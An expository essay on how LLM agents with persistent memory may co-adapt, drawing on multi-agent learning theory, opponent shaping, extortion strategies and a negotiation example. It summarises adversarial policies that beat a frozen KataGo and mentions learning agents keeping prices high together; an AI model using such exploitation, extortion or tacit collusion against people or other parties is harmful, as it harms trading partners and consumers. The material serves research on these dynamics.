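# Persistent memory, deployment-time learning and co-adaptation among LLM agents

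## What does it mean for deployed LLM agents to adapt to each other?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads text and produces text in reply. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal in repeated steps. At each step it reads its situation, including the result of any previous action, and then acts, for example by calling a tool, sending a message or making a bid in a negotiation. Such agents already browse the web and write code. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) that these agents will increasingly interact with one another as more of them are deployed.

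Multi-agent reinforcement learning has long studied what happens when several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that most results about a single learner no longer hold once two or more learn side by side. Their strategies can keep cycling without settling, and one learner can exploit the way another learns. For LLM agents, the first question is whether anything one agent learns about another lasts beyond the conversation.

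### Why the hundredth meeting is like the first

An LLM's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context, which is the text it is given when it answers. Using the model does not change its weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes LLMs as memory-less functions, which retain nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember the previous message only because the software around the model adds earlier output to each new prompt.

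Most developers also keep the weights fixed after release. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that has an external memory, attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated updates. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the pattern "train-then-fix". They trace it to game-playing systems such as TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, which learned extensively before their matches and then played with frozen policies.

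A buying agent and a selling agent, for example, might negotiate every week over the price of one item. In this example, which uses numbers from an experiment in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the item costs the seller 43 to produce, the buyer can pay at most 63, and neither sees the other's figure. A deal at price p earns the seller p − 43 and the buyer 63 − p, so they have 20 to divide. Without a deal, both earn nothing.

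If each negotiation begins with only the agents' standing instructions in context, then in week one hundred the buyer has no record of earlier prices or of the seller's habit of conceding on the last turn. Prices will still vary from week to week because models choose their words partly at random, but earlier negotiations won't influence them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which collaborations between agents are "re-established from scratch" each time. To address it, the survey proposes a social memory that records each collaborator's preferences, strengths and past actions.

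### Weights, memory and the policy

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the odds of each action, in each situation. For an LLM agent it has three inputs:

a ~ π(θ, m, o)

Here a is the action, θ the weights, m the persistent memory (text or data that the agent writes in one episode and reads in later ones) and o the current observation, which includes the conversation so far. The sign ~ means that the agent draws its action from the odds that the policy gives. An episode is one complete run of the task, in the example one week's negotiation. Two update rules can change the policy for good:

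m′ = write(m, e), after an episode

θ′ = train(θ, D), after a training run

Here, e is the record of one episode, including any feedback on it, and D is the training data, which may come from many episodes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents improve over a series of work assignments, combines both rules into a single operator. The operator takes the current weights, the stored state and the new experience, and returns new weights and a new state. If the weights are frozen, it changes only the stored state.

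So a frozen model does not imply a frozen policy. *Memento-Skills* gives the mechanism as a sum. A retrieval rule μ picks an item c from the memory M, the fixed model acts on the situation s together with that item, and the odds of an action are

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the items c in memory.

Suppose the buyer holds out until the last turn with probability 0.9 when it reads a note that this seller yields late, and with probability 0.3 when it reads an unrelated note. If retrieval finds the useful note four times in five, the buyer holds out with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Before the note existed, that probability was 0.3, and it rose without any change to the model's weights.

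Four channels can carry experience forward in this way. In reflection, the agent reviews past outcomes and writes lessons for later use. A memory store keeps notes, past cases or working procedures outside the model and adds the relevant ones to later contexts. In continual fine-tuning, a developer periodically trains the weights further on examples from deployment. Online reinforcement learning (online RL) repeatedly updates the weights using rewards computed from the model's current live interactions. Reflection and memory stores change m, and the two kinds of training change θ.

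Here, deployment-time learning means any lasting change in an agent's policy caused by events after its release, through either route. (*Memento-Skills* uses the term more narrowly, for learning with frozen weights.) The routes differ in speed. A note can affect the very next meeting, but updating weights takes longer. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that learns by online RL, takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect data for the next update, whereas most LLM providers release new models every few months.

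Stored experience can greatly improve a frozen model's performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent using Mistral Large recorded verdicts on its work and later corrections. It succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version with a static document store, and solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. These tasks do not change as the agent improves, but a trading partner might change its behaviour in response.

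### From one-sided learning to a closed loop

Even without memory, the two negotiators respond to each other. If the buyer offers 48 and sounds ready to leave, the seller may drop its price in the next message. The observation o has changed but θ and m have not, so the adjustment disappears when the conversation ends.

Now the buyer gets a notes file. After a few weeks it contains the line "seller asks for 58, then accepts 50 on the last turn", and from then on the buyer waits and offers 50. It earns 13 of the 20 and the seller earns 7. The seller still has no memory, so it doesn't recognize the tactic from one week to the next. Its messages may differ from those of week one because the buyer's messages differ, and the buyer may even quote last week's price, but the seller still uses the same rule to turn what it reads into what it says. This one-sided adaptation ends once the buyer has found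 the best way to bargain with this fixed seller.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger version of this arrangement. An LLM agent runs online shops for a simulated year and buys its stock from 576 suppliers through repeated bargaining. One supplier quotes 149.81 yuan for an item with a market price of 199.75 and will not go below 101.27, a floor the agent never sees. The floor stays the same from one order to the next, so once the agent has won a price from an honest supplier, it never needs to pay that supplier more for the same item. The software drops old parts of the transcript as the context fills up and does not show past deals again, so the agent must write anything it wants to keep into a store of at most twenty notes.

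The suppliers respond to the buyer without adapting to it. Fixed rules set every price and concession, and they take into account how the buyer bargains within a session, so a buyer that concedes quickly meets a firmer supplier. An LLM phrases the suppliers' messages and sees the history of past deals, but it cannot change the price. The bargaining rules stay the same from January to December, whatever the buyer learns.

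Most of the buyers learned little. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing the price down over the year. The strongest learner was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model from the Alibaba team that built the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful. The other models' poor results do not depend on that one, and they suggest that giving an agent a notes file does not guarantee the agent will use it well.

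In the final case, the seller keeps notes too. It records that "this buyer always waits for the last turn and then pays", and stops yielding on the last turn. In the next negotiation it keeps its price at 58. The buyer's note is now out of date, and its offer of 50 ends in no deal. The buyer then writes a new note and adopts a new tactic, which the seller can record in turn. Each agent is now making lasting changes in response to behaviour that the other's earlier changes produced.

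Co-adaptation is a closed loop in which each agent's lasting changes respond to behaviour that the other's changes have altered. To distinguish it from similar cases, suppose a buyer agent and a seller agent have dealt with each other for a year, and we could rerun that year with the buyer frozen as it was in week one. If the seller's notes came out the same, apart from chance, the seller was not responding to the buyer's learning. Rerunning the year with only the seller frozen would test whether the buyer was responding to the seller's learning. The loop is closed only if freezing either agent changes what the other learns.

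A new model release can look like adaptation from outside. Suppose the seller's developer replaces the underlying model, and the next week the seller bargains harder. The seller's policy has changed permanently, but if the developer would have released the same model regardless of how the two agents had interacted, the release is an outside event to which the buyer may then adapt. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparable distinction by requiring that an update depend on the agent's own experience and change its policy persistently. The distinction is less clear if the developer trains the new model on logs of the seller's negotiations, because the release may then be a slow step in the agents' adaptation to each other.

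Mutual learning matters for theory because agents no longer have a fixed target to learn against. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the environment stay the same, because another agent has updated. Under this condition, called non-stationarity, standard single-agent learning methods are no longer guaranteed to converge. Convergence can still be proved in some cases. In *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (2025), two agents take turns improving their policies against each other's latest one, and the paper proves convergence by merging the pair into a single agent. This approach suits partners with a common goal, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a buyer and a seller, where one side's gain on the price is the other side's loss.

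### Best responses in three small games

Three games are enough to show what a closed loop might lead to. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. Garcia Segura and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns the most against the other players' given policies. Defection is the best response here whatever the other player does, because it earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a single round of this game, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

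A player that remembers earlier rounds of this game can use tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Two such players earn 3 each in every round. If one switches to permanent defection, it earns 4 once and 1 from then on. With these payoffs, mutual tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three. Agents that meet once a week and start each meeting with an empty context cannot play tit for tat across weeks, because neither has last week's move to copy. Persistent memory therefore helps an agent find good policies and also adds new ones, some of which support outcomes that a single meeting cannot.

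Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which each player shows heads or tails. The matching player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the matching player earns 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. At q = 0.6, heads is the best response and earns an average of 0.2 a round. A player that notices any bias in the opponent's play can exploit it in this way, but at q = 0.5 there is no bias to exploit. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds and earn zero on average.

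In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time. Two players that always switch to the best response against the other's last move never reach this equilibrium and instead keep cycling through the three moves.

The weekly negotiation has features of all three games. Suppose that on the last turn the buyer's policy is to offer 50 and the seller's is to refuse anything below 50. The seller would lose the deal by demanding more, and the buyer would lose it by offering less. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning works for every price from 43 to 63, so equilibrium alone does not determine how the two sides split the surplus of 20. The split can depend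 on what each side has come to expect of the other, which the agents record in their notes.

A developer also can't solve the problem by training one strong negotiator in advance. Liu and colleagues prove that no single policy in their bargaining games is a best response to every opponent. For example, a seller might give way only on hearing one particular argument out of thousands, and a buyer that has never met this seller will probably not make it. A policy that does well against strangers gets worse deals than it could with a familiar partner, which is the reason to learn about partners.

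It is less clear whether current agents adapt to each other when both keep a record. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain for twenty episodes with all past negotiations in context, under 49 pairings of instructions such as "cunning" or "fairness valuing". They found that one agent's average reward was mostly stagnant between the first five episodes and the last five, and concluded that the models may fail to adapt. That is the natural reading, but when two sides divide a fixed sum, rewards could also stay flat because both sides are learning at the same pace and cancelling out each other's gains.

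The channels also differ in which agents they affect. A buyer's note about a seller can affect only that buyer, while a change to the weights affects every agent that runs on the same model. Which of the four channels lead LLM agents to adapt to each other? When adaptation is mutual, do the agents settle into an equilibrium, cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors, exploit each other's learning, or learn to keep prices high together?

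## What happens when several learners adapt to each other at once?

Researchers studied this question in much simpler programs long before LLM agents had persistent memory. Game theorists have analysed rules for adjusting one's play since the 1950s, and researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have since trained neural networks against each other in games from the prisoner's dilemma to Go. The results vary greatly with the game and the learning rule, but nearly all of this work faces the difficulty that a learner's experience comes from playing opponents that have since changed.

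### Learning against a moving target

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, shows where the trouble starts. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each move it sees a reward r and a new situation s′, and it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

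The maximum is over the next actions b, α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ sets how much future rewards count. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* gives the conditions under which these estimates converge to the correct values. The learner must try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the odds of each reward and each next situation must never change. Another agent's moves affect those odds. Convergence is still guaranteed if that agent follows a fixed rule, even a random one, but if it is learning, the odds change over time and the estimate mixes evidence about the different rules it has followed.

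Suppose the matching player in matching pennies has faced an opponent that showed heads 60% of the time for 100 rounds. On average, heads has earned the player 0.2 a round. The opponent then switches to 30% heads, so heads now loses 0.4 a round. A running average over all rounds stays positive for another 50 rounds, and the player keeps choosing heads at a loss. With a constant step size α of 0.1, the estimate would turn negative after about four rounds, but it would also fluctuate with short runs of luck, even against an opponent that never changed.

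The survey lists discounting old data in this way as one of five responses to non-stationarity. The simplest learners ignore the problem. More complex ones prepare for a known class of opponents, model the opponent from its moves, or reason about how the opponent is reasoning about them.

### One cycle in matching pennies

Let x be the first player's probability of heads, rescaled so that −1 means always tails, 0 means even odds and 1 means always heads. Let y be the second player's probability of heads, rescaled the same way. The first player wants the coins to match and earns xy a round on average, while the second earns −xy. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0.

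Both players here are naive learners, meaning that each improves its own reward while treating the other as a fixed part of the environment. Raising x by one unit adds y to the first player's earnings, and raising y by one unit takes x from the second player's. If both move at the same time with a step of 0.1, the updates are

x′ = x + 0.1y

y′ = y − 0.1x

Suppose the first player starts with a slight preference for heads (x = 0.2, or 60% heads) and the second with even odds.

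| Step | x | y | Who wins over the following steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | Second player |
| 16 | −0.01 | −0.22 | First player |
| 32 | −0.23 | 0.01 | Second player |
| 47 | −0.01 | 0.25 | First player |
| 63 | 0.27 | 0.00 | Second player |

The second player shifts towards tails to exploit the first player's preference for heads. The first player then shifts towards tails too and starts to win, which sends the second player back towards heads. After 63 steps they are back where they began, except that the first player's bias has grown from 0.20 to 0.27.

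The growth follows from the update rule, which makes the new squared distance from the equilibrium (x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)². The cross terms cancel, leaving 1.01(x² + y²). Each step rotates the pair (x, y) by about 5.7 degrees, so a full circuit takes about 63 steps and multiplies the distance by about 1.37. After about 330 steps from this start, one player is showing the same side every round.

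Smaller steps reduce the growth but don't stop the circling. With a step size of 0.01, a circuit takes about 628 updates and adds 3% to the distance from the equilibrium. If the players take turns updating, they stay on a closed loop around the equilibrium. But if the first player stops learning and stays at x = 0.2, the second reaches "always tails" in 50 updates and stays there, winning 0.2 a round.

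Fictitious play is an older rule with a longer memory, in which each player counts all of the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the frequencies converge to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose both players open with heads and repeat their last move whenever the counts are tied. The matching player then plays heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18, tails for 26 and heads for 34. The player's overall share of heads at the end of each run is 100%, 23%, 68%, 37% and 60%, which is approaching one half. Only the averages converge, and within a run anyone who knew the rule could still predict the next move.

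Outside zero-sum games, even the average frequency of each move can fail to settle. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 in which each player has three moves. In matching pennies, each run of repeated moves is about eight rounds longer than the last, but in Shapley's game the runs grow by a roughly constant factor. The latest run therefore always makes up a large share of all play so far, and the frequencies keep swinging.

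### When beating the last opponent is not progress

Many training methods measure improvement by whether a new agent beats the previous one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) examines when this is reliable. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and agent v's result against agent w is f(v) − f(w), so an agent that beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion beats. In a cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of opponents, so no agent is better overall than any other. The paper proves that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

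Colonel Blotto, one of the paper's test games, has a large cyclic part. Each player divides 10 coins among three areas, an area goes to whoever puts more coins there, and the player with more areas wins. The allocation (5, 2, 3) beats (4, 4, 2) by taking the first and third areas. But (6, 3, 1) beats (5, 2, 3), and (4, 4, 2) beats (6, 3, 1). An agent that trains only against its own latest version (self-play) can cycle through these allocations indefinitely. Each update improves its play against the current opponent, but the agent may forget how to beat an earlier one because its training no longer requires it.

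Loops like this can be extremely long. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that if players can send each other n bits of information before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of at least about 2ⁿ strategies. In the proof, each strategy first signals its identity through its moves, and both players then steer the game to the result a table assigns to that pair. In Go, players can signal by where they place stones, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Agents that negotiate in text can also exchange a lot of information before they agree, but the theorem covers only zero-sum games, so it does not apply directly to bargaining.

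These strategies are artificial and mostly weak. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among middling players and few among the best and the worst. They found this shape in strategies sampled from games that people play, but not in some games that theorists designed, including Blotto, where stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies.

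### Why an archive of past opponents damps cycles

One general remedy is to keep past opponents and train each new agent against all of them. In the Blotto example, an agent that has to beat (4, 4, 2), (5, 2, 3) and (6, 3, 1) can play (0, 5, 5), which wins the second and third areas against each of them. Returning to one of the three wouldn't beat them all.

Training against an archive of past opponents also makes an agent's training target change more slowly. If the agent trains only against the latest opponent, each new opponent replaces the whole target. If it trains against an archive of 100 equally weighted opponents, a new one added to the archive gets only about 1% of the weight. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) relies on this effect by having an LLM write programs that compete with all of their predecessors. Fictitious play converges in zero-sum games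 for much the same reason, since each new move counts for less as the record grows.

The archive has to be large enough to cover the relevant styles of play. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this in simulations. They kept the population at a fixed size and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with a strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games. Above a critical size, training converged to the best available strategy in almost every case. In the disc game, a purely cyclic artificial game, no population size stopped the cycling.

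Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with methods that train new agents against an archive of past agents, using either an equal mix or an equilibrium mix of them. In Blotto and a related game, both methods did much better than the final agent from self-play. But when they kept every agent that self-play had produced and compared whole populations, self-play slightly outperformed both methods in Blotto. Some of the archive's benefit in that game therefore seems to come from keeping the old agents available, whether or not new agents train against them.

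Learning against an archive can also stop, because once the archive's equilibrium mix matches the equilibrium of the whole game, no new agent can gain against it. The resulting population is safe against an equilibrium player, but it may be poor at exploiting weak opponents.

### Escalation in hide-and-seek

Opponents that keep responding to each other can develop new strategies rather than repeat old ones. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents received no reward for using the objects. They could lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

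At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from locked boxes. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to climb in using ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to start locking the ramps far away from their shelter. The researchers expected that to be the last stage. By 380 million episodes, however, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

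This sequence escalated because hiders usually kept their old defence when they added a new one. A hider that locks the ramps still has a shelter against a seeker that only chases. In Blotto, by contrast, a player can add coins to one area only by taking them from another, which weakens the area they came from.

Fewer stages of the escalation appeared when the layout of the environment varied less, and training runs that used too few examples per update never reached ramp defence. Baker and colleagues think the environment probably allows no further stages. An arms race can therefore end because the players have used up the strategies their environment allows.

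Reward alone would have been a poor guide to any of this. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues warn that both sides can improve without their rewards showing it, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' bargaining experiment.

### How a weaker player beats a frozen champion

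A policy that has stopped learning can't adapt to its opponents, but they can still search for its weaknesses. A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it compared with equilibrium play. Nobody can calculate this exactly for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, but the results of any opponent that reliably wins give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

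In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents of this kind against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, and the attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights. The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

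The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. This blocked the trick and barely changed KataGo's strength. But repeating the training produced a different attacker, which lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the defended version without search, and 95.7% of games when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Human experts can learn to use the attack themselves. Versions of KataGo trained specifically against it still had the underlying weakness.

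These attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateur Go players, whom KataGo beats, so one of the strongest Go players in existence is part of a cycle. This is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top view that cycles largely disappear at the highest skill levels. Both findings can hold if cycles are rare among players trying to play well in general but easy to reach for an opponent that trains against one particular policy. That kind of opponent is the main concern for a deployed agent with fixed weights. Self-play had already removed KataGo's easily found weaknesses, but not the ones these attackers exploit.

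### When learning leaves both sides worse off

In the games so far, one side's gain is the other's loss. Learning in the prisoner's dilemma can hurt both players. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two players' probabilities of cooperating in a single round. With the payoffs given earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects), the first player's average reward works out as

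V₁ = 1 − c₁ + 3c₂

A naive learner can change only its own probability, so each player lowers it to zero and the pair ends up in mutual defection.

Repeated play of the prisoner's dilemma allows tit for tat, but naive learners rarely find it. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners on an indefinitely repeated version of the game, starting from random policies. Each learner usually learned to defect, even when it had exact calculations of which change to its policy would raise its reward.

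Weak reciprocity helps to explain this. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability g after you cooperate and h after you defect. Cooperating now lowers your reward by 1 in this round and raises your expected reward in the next by 3(g − h). If you value both rounds equally, cooperating increases your total reward only when g − h is more than one third. Random policies reciprocate too little on average, so both players start to defect, and each then gives the other even less reason to cooperate. However, independent learners do not always end up with low rewards. Q-learning programs in simulated markets have learned to keep prices high.

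A player can also use reciprocity to take most of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma one player can impose a fixed linear relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that vanishes in the proof. Extortion is the case where the extorter's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other player's.

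With the payoffs used here, one extortion strategy is to cooperate with probability 0.6 after the other player cooperates and never after it defects. If the other player cooperates in a share q of the rounds, the extorter cooperates in a share 0.6q. In the long run,

extorter's reward = 1 − 0.6q + 3q = 1 + 2.4q

other player's reward = 1 − q + 3(0.6q) = 1 + 0.8q

The extorter's gain over 1 is always three times the other player's. The other player still does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.8 while the extorter gets 3.4. A naive learner will move towards this outcome because every step increases its own reward. If the other player refuses to cooperate, both players get 1, and two extorters who play each other also end up with 1 each. Extortion therefore works best against an opponent that learns but doesn't consider how its learning affects the other side.

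### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Extortion is a form of opponent shaping, which means acting so as to steer how another agent learns. The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, builds shaping into the learning rule itself. A naive learner improves its reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the other agent's current policy, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies. A LOLA agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the other agent has taken one naive learning step Δθ₂. This adds a term to the ordinary update:

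δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ and η are step sizes. The first derivative measures how much a change in the other agent's policy would benefit the LOLA agent. The second measures how much a change in the LOLA agent's policy would alter the direction of the other agent's next update.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is zero. The other player's reward is 1 − c₂ + 3c₁, so cooperating lowers it by 1 whatever the LOLA agent does. In the repeated game, an agent that reciprocates more strongly makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner, and the extra term pushes the agent's learning in that direction. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat. LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a round-robin tournament against a range of other learning methods.

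The extra term also reverses the spiral in matching pennies. With both step sizes at 0.1, it subtracts 0.01x from the first player's update and 0.01y from the second's. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, compared with 1.01 for naive learners, so play slowly spirals inwards. Foerster and colleagues report that LOLA agents also converge to the equilibrium in the repeated game.

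LOLA's weakness is that it assumes the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. LOLA agents may even move away from a stable fixed point where naive learners would have stayed. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several repairs, including COLA, which tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent, and a method that combines LOLA with a more stable update.

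More recent work gets a similar effect without an explicit model of the other agent's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that choose each move from the history of the current game. The networks played half their games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When they trained only against each other, or were told the opponent's identity at the start, they ended up in mutual defection.

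The explanation depends on two speeds of learning. Facing varied opponents taught the networks to adapt within a single game. That made them vulnerable to extortion by agents whose weights changed slowly between games, and a separate experiment confirmed that such an agent could learn to extort them. When two extorters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. These were small networks playing a game with two moves, so separate evidence is needed on whether LLM agents can shape each other in the same way.

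### The conditions for these dynamics

Learners keep changing each other's behaviour only if their updates persist. In the matching pennies example, the players cycle endlessly when both learn, but if one is frozen, the other finishes its search after 50 steps. A frozen agent can still lose badly, as KataGo did, but it doesn't adapt, so any defence has to come from its developers.

The feedback must also depend on what the opponent does. In matching pennies, each player's update depends on the other player's number, so a change in one always changes the other. An agent that learns from thousands of partners at once, or from users' ratings of its writing style, receives a much weaker signal about any one opponent. The archive damps cycles by deliberately making feedback depend less on any one opponent.

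Repeated encounters are also necessary, because a single meeting gives neither side time to discover a pattern and respond to it. The encounters can be with different individuals as long as the same policy recurs. The hide-and-seek agents met in millions of separate episodes, and the agents that Weis and colleagues trained had no names to recognize. Many copies of an LLM agent can run on the same weights, so a weakness that an opponent finds in one copy may be present in all of them.

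Finally, learners chase each other only if they change at comparable speeds. Suppose the first player in matching pennies takes steps of 0.001 while the second still takes steps of 0.1. Starting from the same bias of 0.2, the second player reaches "always tails" in a little over 50 steps, then keeps winning for about 170 more before the first player has corrected its bias. Throughout, the faster learner faces an almost fixed opponent. A buyer that updates its notes after each negotiation is in much the same position against a seller whose weights change every few months, until a new release suddenly makes the buyer's notes out of date.

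## How can reflection and stored memory change what an agent does next?

A note that a selling agent writes after one negotiation can affect the next. Whether the note improves the agent's bargaining depends on the steps in between, from what the software records to how the model uses the note a week later.

### From Reflexion to commercial memory products

In *Reflexion*, one of two 2023 papers that set the pattern for many current designs, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues had an LLM agent retry tasks it had failed. After each failure, the model read the record of its attempt and wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong. The next attempt began with that explanation in context. An agent working on 134 text-based household tasks solved 130 of them within twelve rounds, using each explanation only to retry the task it came from.

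Park, O'Brien and colleagues kept memories for longer in *Generative Agents*, where 25 agents lived in a simulated town. Software logged what each agent observed. After enough important events, the model drew general conclusions, called reflections, from recent entries and added them to the log, so later reflections could build on earlier ones.

Developers can now buy much of this ready-made. In *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic announced a tool that lets its Claude models read and write memory files. Its later product for hosted agents, described in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, also logs every change, so a developer can trace a memory to the session that produced it and restore an earlier version. Microsoft's agent service turns successful runs into written procedures. Shivam reports in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and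 reusable knowledge* that this improved results by about 5% in Microsoft's own evaluations. OpenAI can save the state of a conversation, according to AAIF's overview of current systems, *Agent memory*, but a model still has to draw lessons from what was saved.

Some agents also save skills, which are routines they can run again. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a game-playing agent with a separate model call that rereads the record of play and rewrites the agent's instructions, memories and skills while the game continues. Across 25 games, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills.

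### One note's path from week 12 to week 13

Suppose that on the last turn of the week 12 negotiation, the buyer claims that 50 is its limit and threatens to leave. The seller asks for 58 anyway, and the buyer pays. The seller's cost is 43, so it earns 15 instead of the 7 it would have earned by accepting 50.

The software first saves the transcript and the result. The seller still doesn't know the buyer's true limit, but the record contains the claim and the payment that contradicts it.

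In the reflection step, the model reads this record and is told to extract anything useful for later. A good note would be: "Week 12: buyer claimed a limit of 50, then paid 58. Hold at 58 on the last turn. Seen once." A worse note might attribute the result to the seller's polite closing message, or conclude that all buyers bluff. The outcome alone doesn't rule out either conclusion, so the quality of the note depends heavily on the model. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only unverified guesses, while Opus 5 saved rules that it had checked.

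Next, the software has to reconcile the new note with older ones. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* documents one commercial method. A model labels each new memory as a fact, event, instruction or task and gives it a topic key. A new fact replaces an old one with the same key in search results, but the system keeps the old version. If the seller had an earlier note that this buyer leaves when the price is above 50, the new note would replace it. *Reglos* (Liu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that handles users' changing preferences in a similar way and can also forget facts.

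Before week 13, the software must find the note again. *Generative Agents* scored every memory as

score = recency + importance + relevance

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bluffing note might score 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.4, while yesterday's note about delivery times scores 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt. Cloudflare's system instead searches by keyword, topic, meaning and original wording at the same time, and then ranks the combined results.

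Finally, the model has to act on what it reads. Suppose the buyer makes the same claim in week 13 and would in fact pay 58 with probability 0.8. Holding then earns the seller 0.8 × 15 = 12 on average, and accepting 50 earns 7. If the seller holds with probability 0.3 when it has no note and 0.9 when it has read one, its average earnings are

without the note: 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 7 = 8.5

with the note: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 7 = 11.5

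The note is worth 3 a week, provided the software retrieves it every time.

### How notes affect the evidence for later notes

The seller's choice in week 13 also determines what it can learn that week. If it holds at 58, it finds out whether the buyer was bluffing again. But suppose it had accepted 50 in week 12 and written "this buyer leaves if the price is above 50". It would then accept 50 every week, earn 7 each time and never see any evidence against its note. A later reflection might strengthen the note, since ten deals in a row would look like success.

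The opposite mistake is easier to discover. A seller that wrongly expects a bluff loses deals, and those losses go into the record.

Retrieving an old memory can make an agent more likely to retrieve it again. *Generative Agents* had this effect because it measured a memory's recency from the last time the agent retrieved it.

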